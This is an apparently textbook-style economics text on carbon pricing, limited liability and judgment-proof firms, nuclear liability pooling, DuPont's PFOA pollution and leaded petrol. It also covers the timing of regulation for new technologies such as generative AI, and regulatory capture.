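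Carbon dioxide is well suited to a price because a tonne does the same harm to the climate whoever emits it, and because no victim could trace a flood to one power station. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, tested whether carbon prices have reduced emissions. They searched 16,748 articles and found 80, covering 21 schemes, that estimated the effect of a carbon tax or trading scheme after it began. These studies usually compared places or firms that faced the price with similar ones that did not.

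On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without the carbon price. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the average to 6.8% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 8.1%). Almost half the studies had a medium or high risk of bias in their design, but leaving them out hardly changed the average. Before the correction, 17 schemes had statistically significant reductions, ranging from 5% to 21%. Whether a scheme was a tax or a trading system explained little of the variation between schemes.

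Schemes with higher carbon prices did not achieve larger reductions. China's regional pilot schemes cut emissions by 13.1% with average prices below $8 a tonne, while the European Union's scheme cut them by 7.3% at $20. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think that reductions were probably cheaper in China, and that even a low price may have signalled that the government was serious about emissions. They do not conclude that raising a price has no effect. Research on fuel suggests that a 1% rise in its price reduces consumption by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run.

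A newer survey reaches a similar conclusion. Fernández Salguero (2025), in *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments*, examined 21 earlier reviews and found evidence of "moderate certainty" that carbon taxes and trading reduce emissions. He attributed the limits on this effect to low prices and to governments issuing too many permits. The survey is a preprint by a single author and relies heavily on the 2024 meta-analysis, so it adds little independent confirmation.

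The low prices matter most for the choice between public and private correction. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm. A firm that pays $20 a tonne has a reason to make reductions that cost less than $20 a tonne, but not one that costs $50, although society would gain about $140 from it. Any of the remaining $170 that fuel taxes or other rules do not cover is residual harm, the part of an external harm that existing taxes, rules and liability leave unpriced. Fewer than ten of the studies in the meta-analysis examined schemes with average prices above $30, so there is little direct evidence of what a price close to the full harm would do. Researchers had also evaluated only 20 of the 73 carbon-pricing schemes in force in 2023.

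Lower emissions are also only a step towards less harm. Cleaner air should improve health, but *Health co-benefits and trade-offs of carbon pricing* (Cuevas, Nachtigall and colleagues, 2024) found 58 publications on how carbon pricing affects health, all of them modelling studies.

The best-known evidence on safety rules is the Environmental Protection Agency's 1997 study, *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990*. The Act is the main American law on air pollution and works largely by limiting what factories, power stations and cars may emit. The agency compared the actual history of those twenty years with a model in which controls stayed as they were in 1970. It estimated the benefits at about $22 trillion and the direct compliance costs at about $0.5 trillion, in 1990 dollars.

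The benefits could have been between about $6 trillion and $49 trillion, and most of them came from preventing early deaths, which the agency valued at $4.8 million each. The agency was also judging its own programme. Still, even the low estimate is more than ten times the cost, so the law's total benefits would exceed its costs even if each life were valued much lower. The total does not show that each rule was worth having, because large gains from a few rules, such as those that took lead out of petrol, could outweigh losses from others.

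The table below matches four kinds of harm to the instruments that suit them. Many harms belong in more than one row, which is another reason to combine instruments.

| Kind of harm | Example | Instrument to start with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and measurable | Carbon dioxide from a power station | A tax, or a cap if harm rises steeply past a threshold | The government may set the price far below the harm |
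| Rare and traceable | A crane that falls on a neighbouring building | Strict liability, backed by a modest safety standard | Lawsuits are expensive, and some victims never sue |
| Rare and ruinous | The collapse of a dam | Safety rules that apply before the activity starts, with liability as a supplement | The regulator may misjudge a risk that has seldom materialized |
| Diffuse and delayed | Cancer years after exposure to a chemical | Safety rules and compulsory testing, plus a tax where the government can estimate the harm per unit | Harm can build up for years before anyone recognizes it |

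## What happens when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes?

A judgment-proof firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how such a firm decides how careful to be, which risky activities to take on and whether to buy insurance.

### Shavell's model

In the model, a firm chooses a level of care, *x*, measured by its cost. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the firm takes more care, but each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, *L*, and the firm's assets, *y*, are worth less than that. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

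*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

Under strict liability, the firm can't lose more than its assets. If it cares only about its average profit, it therefore minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*.

The second formula does not include the harm *L*. A firm with $2 billion in assets would take the same care whether an accident would cause $3 billion or $300 billion of harm, because it can lose no more than its assets.

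Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance this year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $20 million, so society would save $80 million by spending $50 million. But if the plant's owner has only $2 billion, it can't pay more than that, and the precaution would cut its expected payment only from $20 million to $4 million. The owner would spend $50 million to save $16 million, so it doesn't take the precaution.

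The table gives the expected cost to firms of different sizes, counting both the precaution and any damages.

| Firm's assets | Without the precaution, either rule | With it, strict liability | With it, negligence | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $54 million | $50 million | Under neither rule |
| $5.5 billion | $55 million | $61 million | $50 million | Only under negligence |
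| $8 billion | $80 million | $66 million | $50 million | Under both rules |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $70 million | $50 million | Under both rules |

Under strict liability, the firm takes the $50 million precaution only if its assets exceed $6.25 billion. Under negligence, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing, $5 billion is enough. The thresholds differ because careful firms still have accidents. Under strict liability, a firm that takes the precaution still has a 0.2% chance of losing everything, so the precaution saves it only 0.8% of its assets on average, which comes to $50 million for a firm with $6.25 billion. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole 1% risk of having to pay, which saves a firm with $5 billion the same amount.

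Shavell proves a more general version of this result. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets. Under negligence, a poor firm behaves as it would under strict liability, but a firm whose assets exceed a certain threshold, which is still below the possible harm, takes all the care the law requires.

A negligence rule therefore makes firms that are moderately short of money take more care, but it leaves the victims of a careful firm with nothing, even if the firm could have paid them several billion dollars.

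Limited assets also lead firms to take on too many risky activities. Suppose the plant would earn $60 million this year before the cost of precautions and accidents. If the firm with $2 billion runs the plant without the precaution, it expects to pay $20 million in damages and make a profit of $40 million. Society loses $40 million, because the expected harm is $100 million. Even with the precaution, the plant would cost society $70 million, which is more than the $60 million it would earn, so the firm should not run it at all.

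Insurance could in principle correct both mistakes, but a firm that cannot pay has little reason to buy it. Without the precaution, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100 million, of which $80 million would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. A firm that cares only about average profit would not buy the policy. A firm that dislikes risk might buy it to protect its own $2 billion, but Shavell finds that it will do so only if its assets are above a critical level, so the firms least able to pay for the harm are also the least likely to insure against it.

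### Pollution after the Bestfoods ruling

A rich company can put itself in a similar position by moving its dangerous work into a subsidiary. Suppose a company with $10 billion transfers the chemical plant to a subsidiary with $2 billion. If courts will not make the parent pay the subsidiary's debts, the most the company can lose in an accident falls from $10 billion to $2 billion, and the precaution is no longer worth its cost.

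In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) tested whether companies respond to this kind of protection. They studied Superfund, the 1980 US law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, often long after they have closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, but some cost far more. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco. Both went bankrupt, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

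When a subsidiary could not pay, its parent's liability used to depend on which federal circuit, the group of states covered by one appeals court, the plant was in. In some circuits, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Others had a narrower rule. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that, nationwide, a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in the circuits with the broader rule and changed little in the others.

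Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups before and after the ruling, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals, so changes affecting a whole company or chemical market should not distort the results. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released about 5–9% more toxic waste to the ground than the other plants.

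Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so higher production probably doesn't explain the increase. Plants did, however, make 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. The effects were concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, which fits Shavell's model, since a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary may be unable to pay. The effects also came mainly from plants whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

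The 5–9% increase may be small because, even before the ruling, parents did not have to pay in every case and most subsidiaries could presumably cover their own cleanup costs. The study measures the effect of one change in the law, not how much less firms would pollute if they always had to pay in full. It also measures pounds of waste rather than harm to people.

### Insurance for Texas oil wells

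Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a change in the opposite direction, when Texas made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape their debts through bankruptcy. Producers are supposed to plug a well with cement after production ends, because an open well can contaminate groundwater and leak methane. If the producer has gone out of business, nobody is left to pay for this work, and the state must plug the "orphan well" or leave it open.

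In 2001, the Texas legislature required every oil and gas producer to post a bond. A producer could deposit its own money with the state or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the producer fails without cleaning up. Insurers charge more to producers that are short of money or have poor safety records. Boomhower's 2015 thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, explains that each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and that the renewal date depended on when it had first applied. For the period from March 2002 to February 2003, Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet.

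The requirement drove many small producers out of business. According to Boomhower's online appendix, the share of firms leaving the industry that year rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the share leaving rose from 16.5% in the previous year to 28.3%. Among the largest fifth, it hardly changed (7.0% and 7.1%). Firms in the smallest four-fifths that stayed cut their output by about 5%.

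Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of oil and gas leases changed hands in the year of the rollout, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. We would expect this from Shavell's model if some small firms had been profitable only because others bore part of their costs.

Pollution and accidents also fell:

| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
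|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing firms | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

Afterwards, departing firms left about 3 orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Large firms had little to change. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that violations by small drillers declined noticeably while those by large drillers did not.

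The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the rest. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared statewide totals before and after June 2001, when the law passed. No firm needed a bond under the new rule until nine months later, and something else might have made drilling safer in the meantime. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was smaller but still large, at 51%. The evidence on departures is stronger because the requirement reached firms at close to random times, and the effect was largest for the firms with the fewest assets.

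### Requiring assets or insurance

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. If only firms with $10 billion could run the chemical plant, its owner could always pay for the accident. But Shavell points out that this rule would exclude firms that could easily pay for the expected harm. With the precaution, the expected harm is $20 million a year. A firm with $1 billion could pay that every year and still run the plant well. Industries with high minimums would also have fewer competitors.

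Compulsory insurance lets smaller firms operate, because they pay an annual premium instead of holding the full amount. It works very well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. For the chemical plant, the premium would be $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it, so any firm would spend the $50 million on the precaution. It would also run the plant only when that was best for society, which is when the plant earned more than $70 million.

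Compulsory insurance may make firms less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions. An insurer can check that a power company has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the company trains its operators. In that case, a fully insured company doesn't lower its premium by training them better, and it no longer risks its own assets in an accident, as it would without insurance. When Shavell was writing, the Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently because it feared that insured people would be less careful.

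The size of the bond matters too. The Texas requirement had large effects even though, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021), the bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. A bond that is too small still drives out the firms that insurers trust least, but it leaves the remaining firms with a reason to abandon the wells that cost the most to plug.

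### Making parents and lenders liable

A third remedy is to make a richer party, such as a parent company or a lender, share the liability. The Bestfoods results suggest that a parent's liability affects how it runs its subsidiaries. In Shavell's account, shared liability reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control what the firm does. A parent can usually order its subsidiary to install new equipment, while a bank can demand an inspection before it lends but cannot easily supervise a plant from day to day.

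Lenders can also refuse to lend, and they may turn away good projects along with bad ones. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reproduces a Financial Times report, describes Japanese concern that state-backed lenders might have to pay for an accident at reactors they were helping to finance in Tennessee and Alabama. American officials had reportedly assured them they would not, but the promise was not legally binding, and the two governments were still negotiating.

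A parent company that cannot use a subsidiary to avoid liability may instead sell the dangerous business to an unrelated firm with few assets. Suppose an old well has $30,000 of oil left, after production costs, and will cost $80,000 to plug. The well is worth minus $50,000 to a solvent owner who will have to plug it, but $30,000 to a firm that expects to be bankrupt before the plugging is due. Both gain if the solvent owner gives the well to that firm, but the public is left with an unplugged well.

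Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, looked for this pattern in hundreds of thousands of American well transfers between 1992 and 2023. They found that wells changed hands more often as they aged and their revenue fell, and that low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. After changing hands, the wells produced about as much as other wells but were less likely to be plugged. Even if weaker firms bought old wells because they could run them more cheaply, that would not explain why they plugged fewer of them. The Texas bond requirement had moved leases towards stronger firms, so who buys the wells seems to depend on whether buyers must show in advance that they can pay.

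### Safety rules and criminal penalties

A regulator could order every plant to take the $50 million precaution. Shavell pointed out in his comparison of liability and regulation that this works however poor the firm is, provided the regulator knows which precautions are worth their cost.

Even under a perfect safety rule, firms do too much risky activity. Once the firm with $2 billion has taken the precaution, it expects to pay another $4 million in damages under strict liability. It will therefore run the plant if the plant earns more than $54 million, although the full cost to society is $70 million. A $16 million tax would make up the difference, but to set it, the government would have to estimate a probability as small as 0.2%.

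Managers could also face prison, which remains a threat even when the firm has no money left. Shavell thinks this threat could deter people who have little else to lose, but notes that criminal penalties are expensive for society to impose. A court would also have to find a manager personally to blame, and in a large organization there may not be one.

### Pooling risk across an industry

A whole industry may be able to pay for the worst accident even when no single firm can. The American nuclear industry has worked this way for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it expected companies would not build reactors if they faced unlimited liability. The Act limits what the industry must pay and ensures that money is available up to that limit.

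The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of accident coverage for reactors of at least 100 megawatts. First, each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage exceeds this amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $15.5 billion, which a 5% surcharge on the second layer can raise to about $16.3 billion.

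The first layer is cheap, with an average premium in 2025 of about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The second layer costs nothing until an accident happens, and then each owner pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. If owners had to pay the full $158 million per reactor, victims could wait more than six years for the last of the money.

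No accident has yet drawn on the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in all, first for evacuated families' living expenses and later to settle a lawsuit by local residents. Quick payment is one of the main arguments for the scheme, and after a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

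For other releases, the law is less settled. Courts in three circuits protect a company from liability if it met federal safety standards, while those in a fourth allow victims to sue it under stricter state standards. In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to resolve the disagreement, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). Where courts protect a company that meets the federal standards, it has no reason to fear liability, so its victims depend on the regulator having set those standards well.

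Pooling is much better at compensating victims than at preventing accidents. Suppose a reactor causes $10 billion of harm. Its insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors share the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays no more for it than the other owners pay for each of theirs. A $50 million precaution that cut the chance of this accident from 1% to 0.2% would save that owner only $800,000 in expected payments to the pool. The chemical firm with $2 billion would have saved $16 million.

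Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and every owner has an interest in how safely the others operate, because all of them would have to pay if one had an accident. But owners save so little on liability by being careful that protecting the public falls mostly to the regulator, who can refuse a licence or shut down a reactor.

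Critics of the Act consider the limit an unjustified subsidy. A company with $50 billion could afford to pay far more than its share of the pool, but the law doesn't require it to. Supporters reply that without the scheme, victims might receive less money, and later. Both can be right, since the limit lowers the cost of running a reactor and the pool guarantees payment up to the limit.

Owners of the smallest reactors have even less to pay. As of 2025, owners of reactors below 100 megawatts did not have to join the pool. They had to carry at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government would pay for harm beyond that until total liability reached its cap of $560 million. Because these owners pay for only the first $74 million, they have even less financial reason to find out how much damage an accident could do, though it may well be less than a large reactor would cause.

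The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. If three reactors at one American site had a similar accident, the industry would be liable for at most $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the victims for the rest, and the Price-Anderson Act does not specify where the money would come from.

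## Does regulation arrive too late?

Before a public rule can correct a harm, someone has to discover the harm and prove it to people with the power to act, and the government has to pass the rule and enforce it. Any of these steps can take years. Discovery depends mostly on science, proof on who holds the evidence, passage on a political majority, and enforcement on inspectors and courts.

A firm is often decades ahead of everyone else on the first step because it chose the substance, runs the laboratory tests, and can examine its own workers. American companies sell about 85,000 chemicals, far more than regulators can watch, and a person made ill by one may never have heard of it. A firm that keeps quiet delays the other three steps and keeps earning its profit. Even if it eventually pays, it gains by paying later because it can invest the money in the meantime.

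### DuPont and PFOA

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use thousands of internal documents from lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont to work out what the company knew and when. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA, also called C8) to make the non-stick material Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the Ohio River, the air and landfills.

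By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical stayed in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, passed on a study in which exposed rats had young with eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had the same kind of defects. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit, but told neither the authorities nor the people living nearby.

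In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water around the plant and found PFOA in it. That May, senior executives met to decide whether to give up PFOA, keep using it and incinerate the waste, or keep using it without an incinerator. The medical and legal departments favoured giving it up, but the executives feared losing $100 million to $200 million a year in profit and decided to continue without the incinerator. DuPont later more than doubled production.

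The documents do not prove that anyone knowingly decided to injure the neighbours. A memo on the meeting records a consensus that low, long-term exposure to PFOA was no health hazard, although it leaves out important findings. But DuPont also avoided learning more. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

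Outsiders began to find out only after the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, sued the company. Their neighbours followed with a class action over drinking water. As part of the class-action settlement, DuPont agreed to an independent scientific panel, which in 2012 linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 3,500 of the 70,000 people who had drunk the water had one of these diseases, though some of them would have fallen ill anyway. DuPont settled their claims in 2017 for $670.7 million. In 2024, forty years after the executives' meeting, the US Environmental Protection Agency limited PFOA in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion. DuPont had once set itself a guideline 250 times higher.

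### Why polluting could pay

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales convert these and all later sums to their value in 1984, when a dollar due decades later was worth only a few cents. In those terms, the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million. They put the harm at $369 million, counting only the six diseases among the 70,000 residents and leaving out environmental damage. The estimate is rough, but the incinerator would have been worth building even if it had prevented just over 5% of that harm.

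For shareholders, the relevant figure was what DuPont would have to pay. Its known payments between 1997 and 2017 came to about $1.1 billion, which in 1984 was worth only about $100 million because most of the money was due so late. A company that cared only about profit would therefore have built the incinerator if

chance of having to pay × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which means a chance above 19%.

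Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives would have put the chance that high, because it took several unlikely events to make DuPont pay. The Tennants found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies, so he knew how to find a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. DuPont's own lawyer had written frank emails without realizing that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a hazardous substance claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take a blood test and be interviewed, which produced a study of about 65,000 people. If each of these four events had a 50% chance, and DuPont would have escaped if any one of them had not happened, the chance that it would have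 to pay was about 6%.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Almost any chain of events looks unlikely afterwards, and DuPont might have been exposed in some other way. Nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind. The 19% figure also leaves out lost reputation and any payments after 2017, and including them would lower it.

The effect of delay is easier to establish. If every payment had come ten years earlier, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and a 7.4% chance of having to pay would have been enough to make the incinerator worthwhile for DuPont. If the payments had come twenty years earlier, a chance of less than 3% would have been enough.

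### Why fines, lawsuits and reputation failed

The fines were small. West Virginia fined DuPont $200,000 in 1997, and in 2005 the company paid $16.5 million to settle the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it had withheld information. Discounted to 1984, the settlement was worth about $2 million, a fraction of the cost of the incinerator.

The Environmental Protection Agency could do little earlier because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals already in use as safe unless there was evidence of a substantial risk. Companies held most of that evidence and were supposed to report it. In 1991, the agency offered reduced penalties for late reports and received 11,000 of them, four times as many as it had received in the previous fifteen years.

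Lawsuits came too late to affect the 1984 decision, for the reasons shown in the calculation. Companies can add to the delay by paying a victim extra to keep a settlement secret, so the next victim has to start from nothing. DuPont also gained time when a team it had appointed jointly with the regulator replaced the company's guideline of 1 part per billion with one of 150. Higher damages would not necessarily have helped, because a company that expects to pay more if it is found out also gains more from hiding the evidence.

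The people in charge suffered little damage to their reputations. When the press began covering the story in 2003, nineteen of the twenty-nine directors from 1984 had already died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage for the executives named in the documents and found that only the former medical director was mentioned in connection with PFOA. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell, which praised his commitment to sustainability. Other researchers have found that companies' reputations suffer little when they harm outsiders rather than customers or investors.

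Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it was a respected company and should have been among the least likely to behave this way. But one case cannot show how common such behaviour is. The public has DuPont's documents only because people sued, and a company that installed an incinerator in 1984 would have left no similar public record.

### Leaded petrol

Warnings about leaded petrol were public from the start. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Scientists warned of the danger to health in 1922, and sales began the next year. In October 1924, five workers who had been making the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. But in January 1926, a committee of experts reported that it saw no good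 grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Its study had lasted only months, too short to detect damage that builds up over years, and the committee asked for further research. Industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and refiners fought them in court until 1976. The American ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took full effect in 1996, 74 years after the first warnings. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

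The harm from leaded fuel was discovered almost immediately, but proving it took about half a century. By then, millions of cars had engines designed for leaded fuel, and refineries had to be rebuilt to make unleaded fuel. This is partly why the ban came 23 years after the first limits.

### Acting before the harm is known

David Collingridge described this pattern in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

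His dilemma fits leaded petrol better than PFOA. An incinerator was still cheap in 1984, and the people at the meeting knew enough to see the case for one. The public stayed unaware for so long because DuPont kept its findings to itself.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the model, the technology raises productivity in many industries, and society learns about its risks over time. The paper's main example is generative AI, for which many legislatures are still writing their first laws.

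Suppose an industry would gain 10 by adopting a technology this year rather than next. The technology has a 20% chance of proving harmful during that year, and if it does, an industry that has already adopted it cannot stop using it and loses 100. The expected loss is 20, so the industry should wait. An industry that would lose only 30 has an expected loss of 6 and should adopt now. If the year passes without trouble and the chance of harm falls to 5%, the first industry's expected loss drops to 5, and it should adopt too. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting where the damage would be small or easy to reverse. In the model, adoption typically speeds up over time.

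It may be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. An industry that waits a year loses one year's gain at today's productivity. If it adopts the technology and cannot go back, any damage continues in all later years and grows as the technology becomes more productive. Faster growth can therefore increase the possible damage by more than it increases the gain lost by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper stated this result for any damage proportional to the productivity gains, but the published version also requires the damage to be large.

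Unregulated firms adopt AI at the wrong pace because they do not bear all of the damage. Applying the same rule to every industry helps, but it usually cannot produce the best path of adoption because the risks differ. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best combination may be a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors.

The example assumes that people learn something during a year of waiting even if nobody uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans questions this. If people learn about harms mainly from use, an industry that waits will face the same 20% chance next year and will have given up 10 for nothing. In a 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. The longer text in the Oman Observer,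 *The right way to regulate AI*, adds that society should look for ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

The two arguments overlap more than they seem to, since both allow early use where it is easy to reverse. But small trials are better at finding harms that appear quickly. A two-year trial of PFOA in one town might have found nothing wrong with the residents. People also have to share what they learn from early use, and regulators learned almost nothing from the half century in which DuPont used PFOA.

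### The case against haste

Regulating early can discourage useful products. In the 1980s and 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued the companies that had supplied the material, including DuPont. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2022 that patenting of medical implants fell by about 35% after the threat of liability spread to suppliers. That threat came from courts rather than regulators, but an early safety rule can have the same effect. The people who would have benefited from an implant that was never developed are hard to identify, so they seldom complain.

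A hasty rule may also regulate the wrong thing. In 2013, DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a related chemical whose long-term health effects were still uncertain. Both belong to a family of more than 12,000 known chemicals, so a rule that names only one may do little more than lead firms to switch to another.

Early rules can also protect established products. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated new chemicals more strictly than those already on the market, which gave old products such as PFOA an advantage over possible replacements that might have been safer.

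Shapira and Zingales suggest being cautious only where mistakes are permanent. Companies would have to show that chemicals that do not break down in the environment are safe before selling them, but could sell other chemicals until someone proved them harmful. They accept that requiring proof of safety would probably discourage some innovation. The European Union's more cautious approach has not solved the problem, because its regulators still need substantial evidence to classify a chemical as persistent, and industry lobbies against restrictions on widely used ones.

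### What a firm owes while the law catches up

Friedman thought that people who wanted firms to act before the law required it had failed to persuade their fellow citizens. In West Virginia, nobody had tried to persuade the citizens, because nobody had told them about PFOA. Telling them would have left the decision about the risk with the public, as Friedman wanted. Even someone who accepts most of his argument therefore has a strong reason to support a duty to disclose.

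Disclosure alone would not have protected anyone while the public was deciding. A firm that knows of a serious risk before others should also take precautions that cost little compared with the harm it has reason to expect. For DuPont, this meant an incinerator costing $1 million a year, about 1% of the lower estimate of the annual profit at stake.

Regulatory delay does not by itself give firms a duty much wider than disclosure. After 1926, the dispute over leaded petrol was public, and the government had considered a ban and decided against it. A refiner that gave up lead on its own would have had to spend more to make equally good fuel, and drivers could have bought leaded petrol elsewhere. Someone who thinks the refiner should have given up lead anyway needs a further argument, such as Heath's view that firms should not profit from market failures. The refiner would still have had a duty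 to disclose anything it had learned about lead that the public had not.

A purely moral duty would probably not have changed DuPont's decision, because its executives had much to gain from silence. A shareholder vote of the kind Hart and Zingales favour would have done little good either, since the shareholders knew no more about the pollution than the neighbours did. Shapira and Zingales propose letting employees who reveal pollution sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as American law already allows in cases of fraud against the government. They would also make it easier for victims to claim compound interest on damages, so that firms gain less by dragging out a case.

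The wording of a disclosure law also matters. The 1976 Act required companies to report only "substantial" risks, so a company could tell itself that its evidence did not yet show one. By 1984, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, stayed in the body and was in the local tap water. A law that required companies to report these three kinds of fact would have left much less to DuPont's judgement.

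## Do regulators serve the public or the firms they regulate?

A government that learns of a harm in time may still write a weak rule, because the firms that cause the harm usually care more about the rule than anyone else does. For example, Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) report in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* that American peanut quotas, import restrictions and price supports moved an average of $255 million a year from consumers to producers between 1982 and 1987. Each consumer lost $1.23 a year, and each farmer gained $11,100. A farmer could therefore sensibly spend thousands of dollars defending a policy that wasn't worth a consumer's time to study.

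Pollution often follows the same pattern. In the earlier example with three million neighbours, the factory gained $10 million by staying dirty and each neighbour lost $10. The neighbours have far more votes, but few of them will find out how their representative voted on smoke regulation. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

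### Stigler's theory and Peltzman's amendment

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation for itself, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, political parties supply the regulation an industry wants in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or jobs for party workers. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded campaigns to replace him. People who dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards won't give him enough support to make up for this, because most of them hardly notice each policy. ProMarket (2021), an economics publication from the University of Chicago, traces part of this argument to Mancur Olson, who had explained why small groups organize more easily than large ones.

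Stigler thought industries would usually prefer protection from competitors over cash, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also tested the theory on trucks, which were taking business from the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks competed with them less), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation. A regulator who cared only about the public would also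 have considered road surfaces, so the railways had influence but not complete control. A second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results, which Stigler said were not robust.

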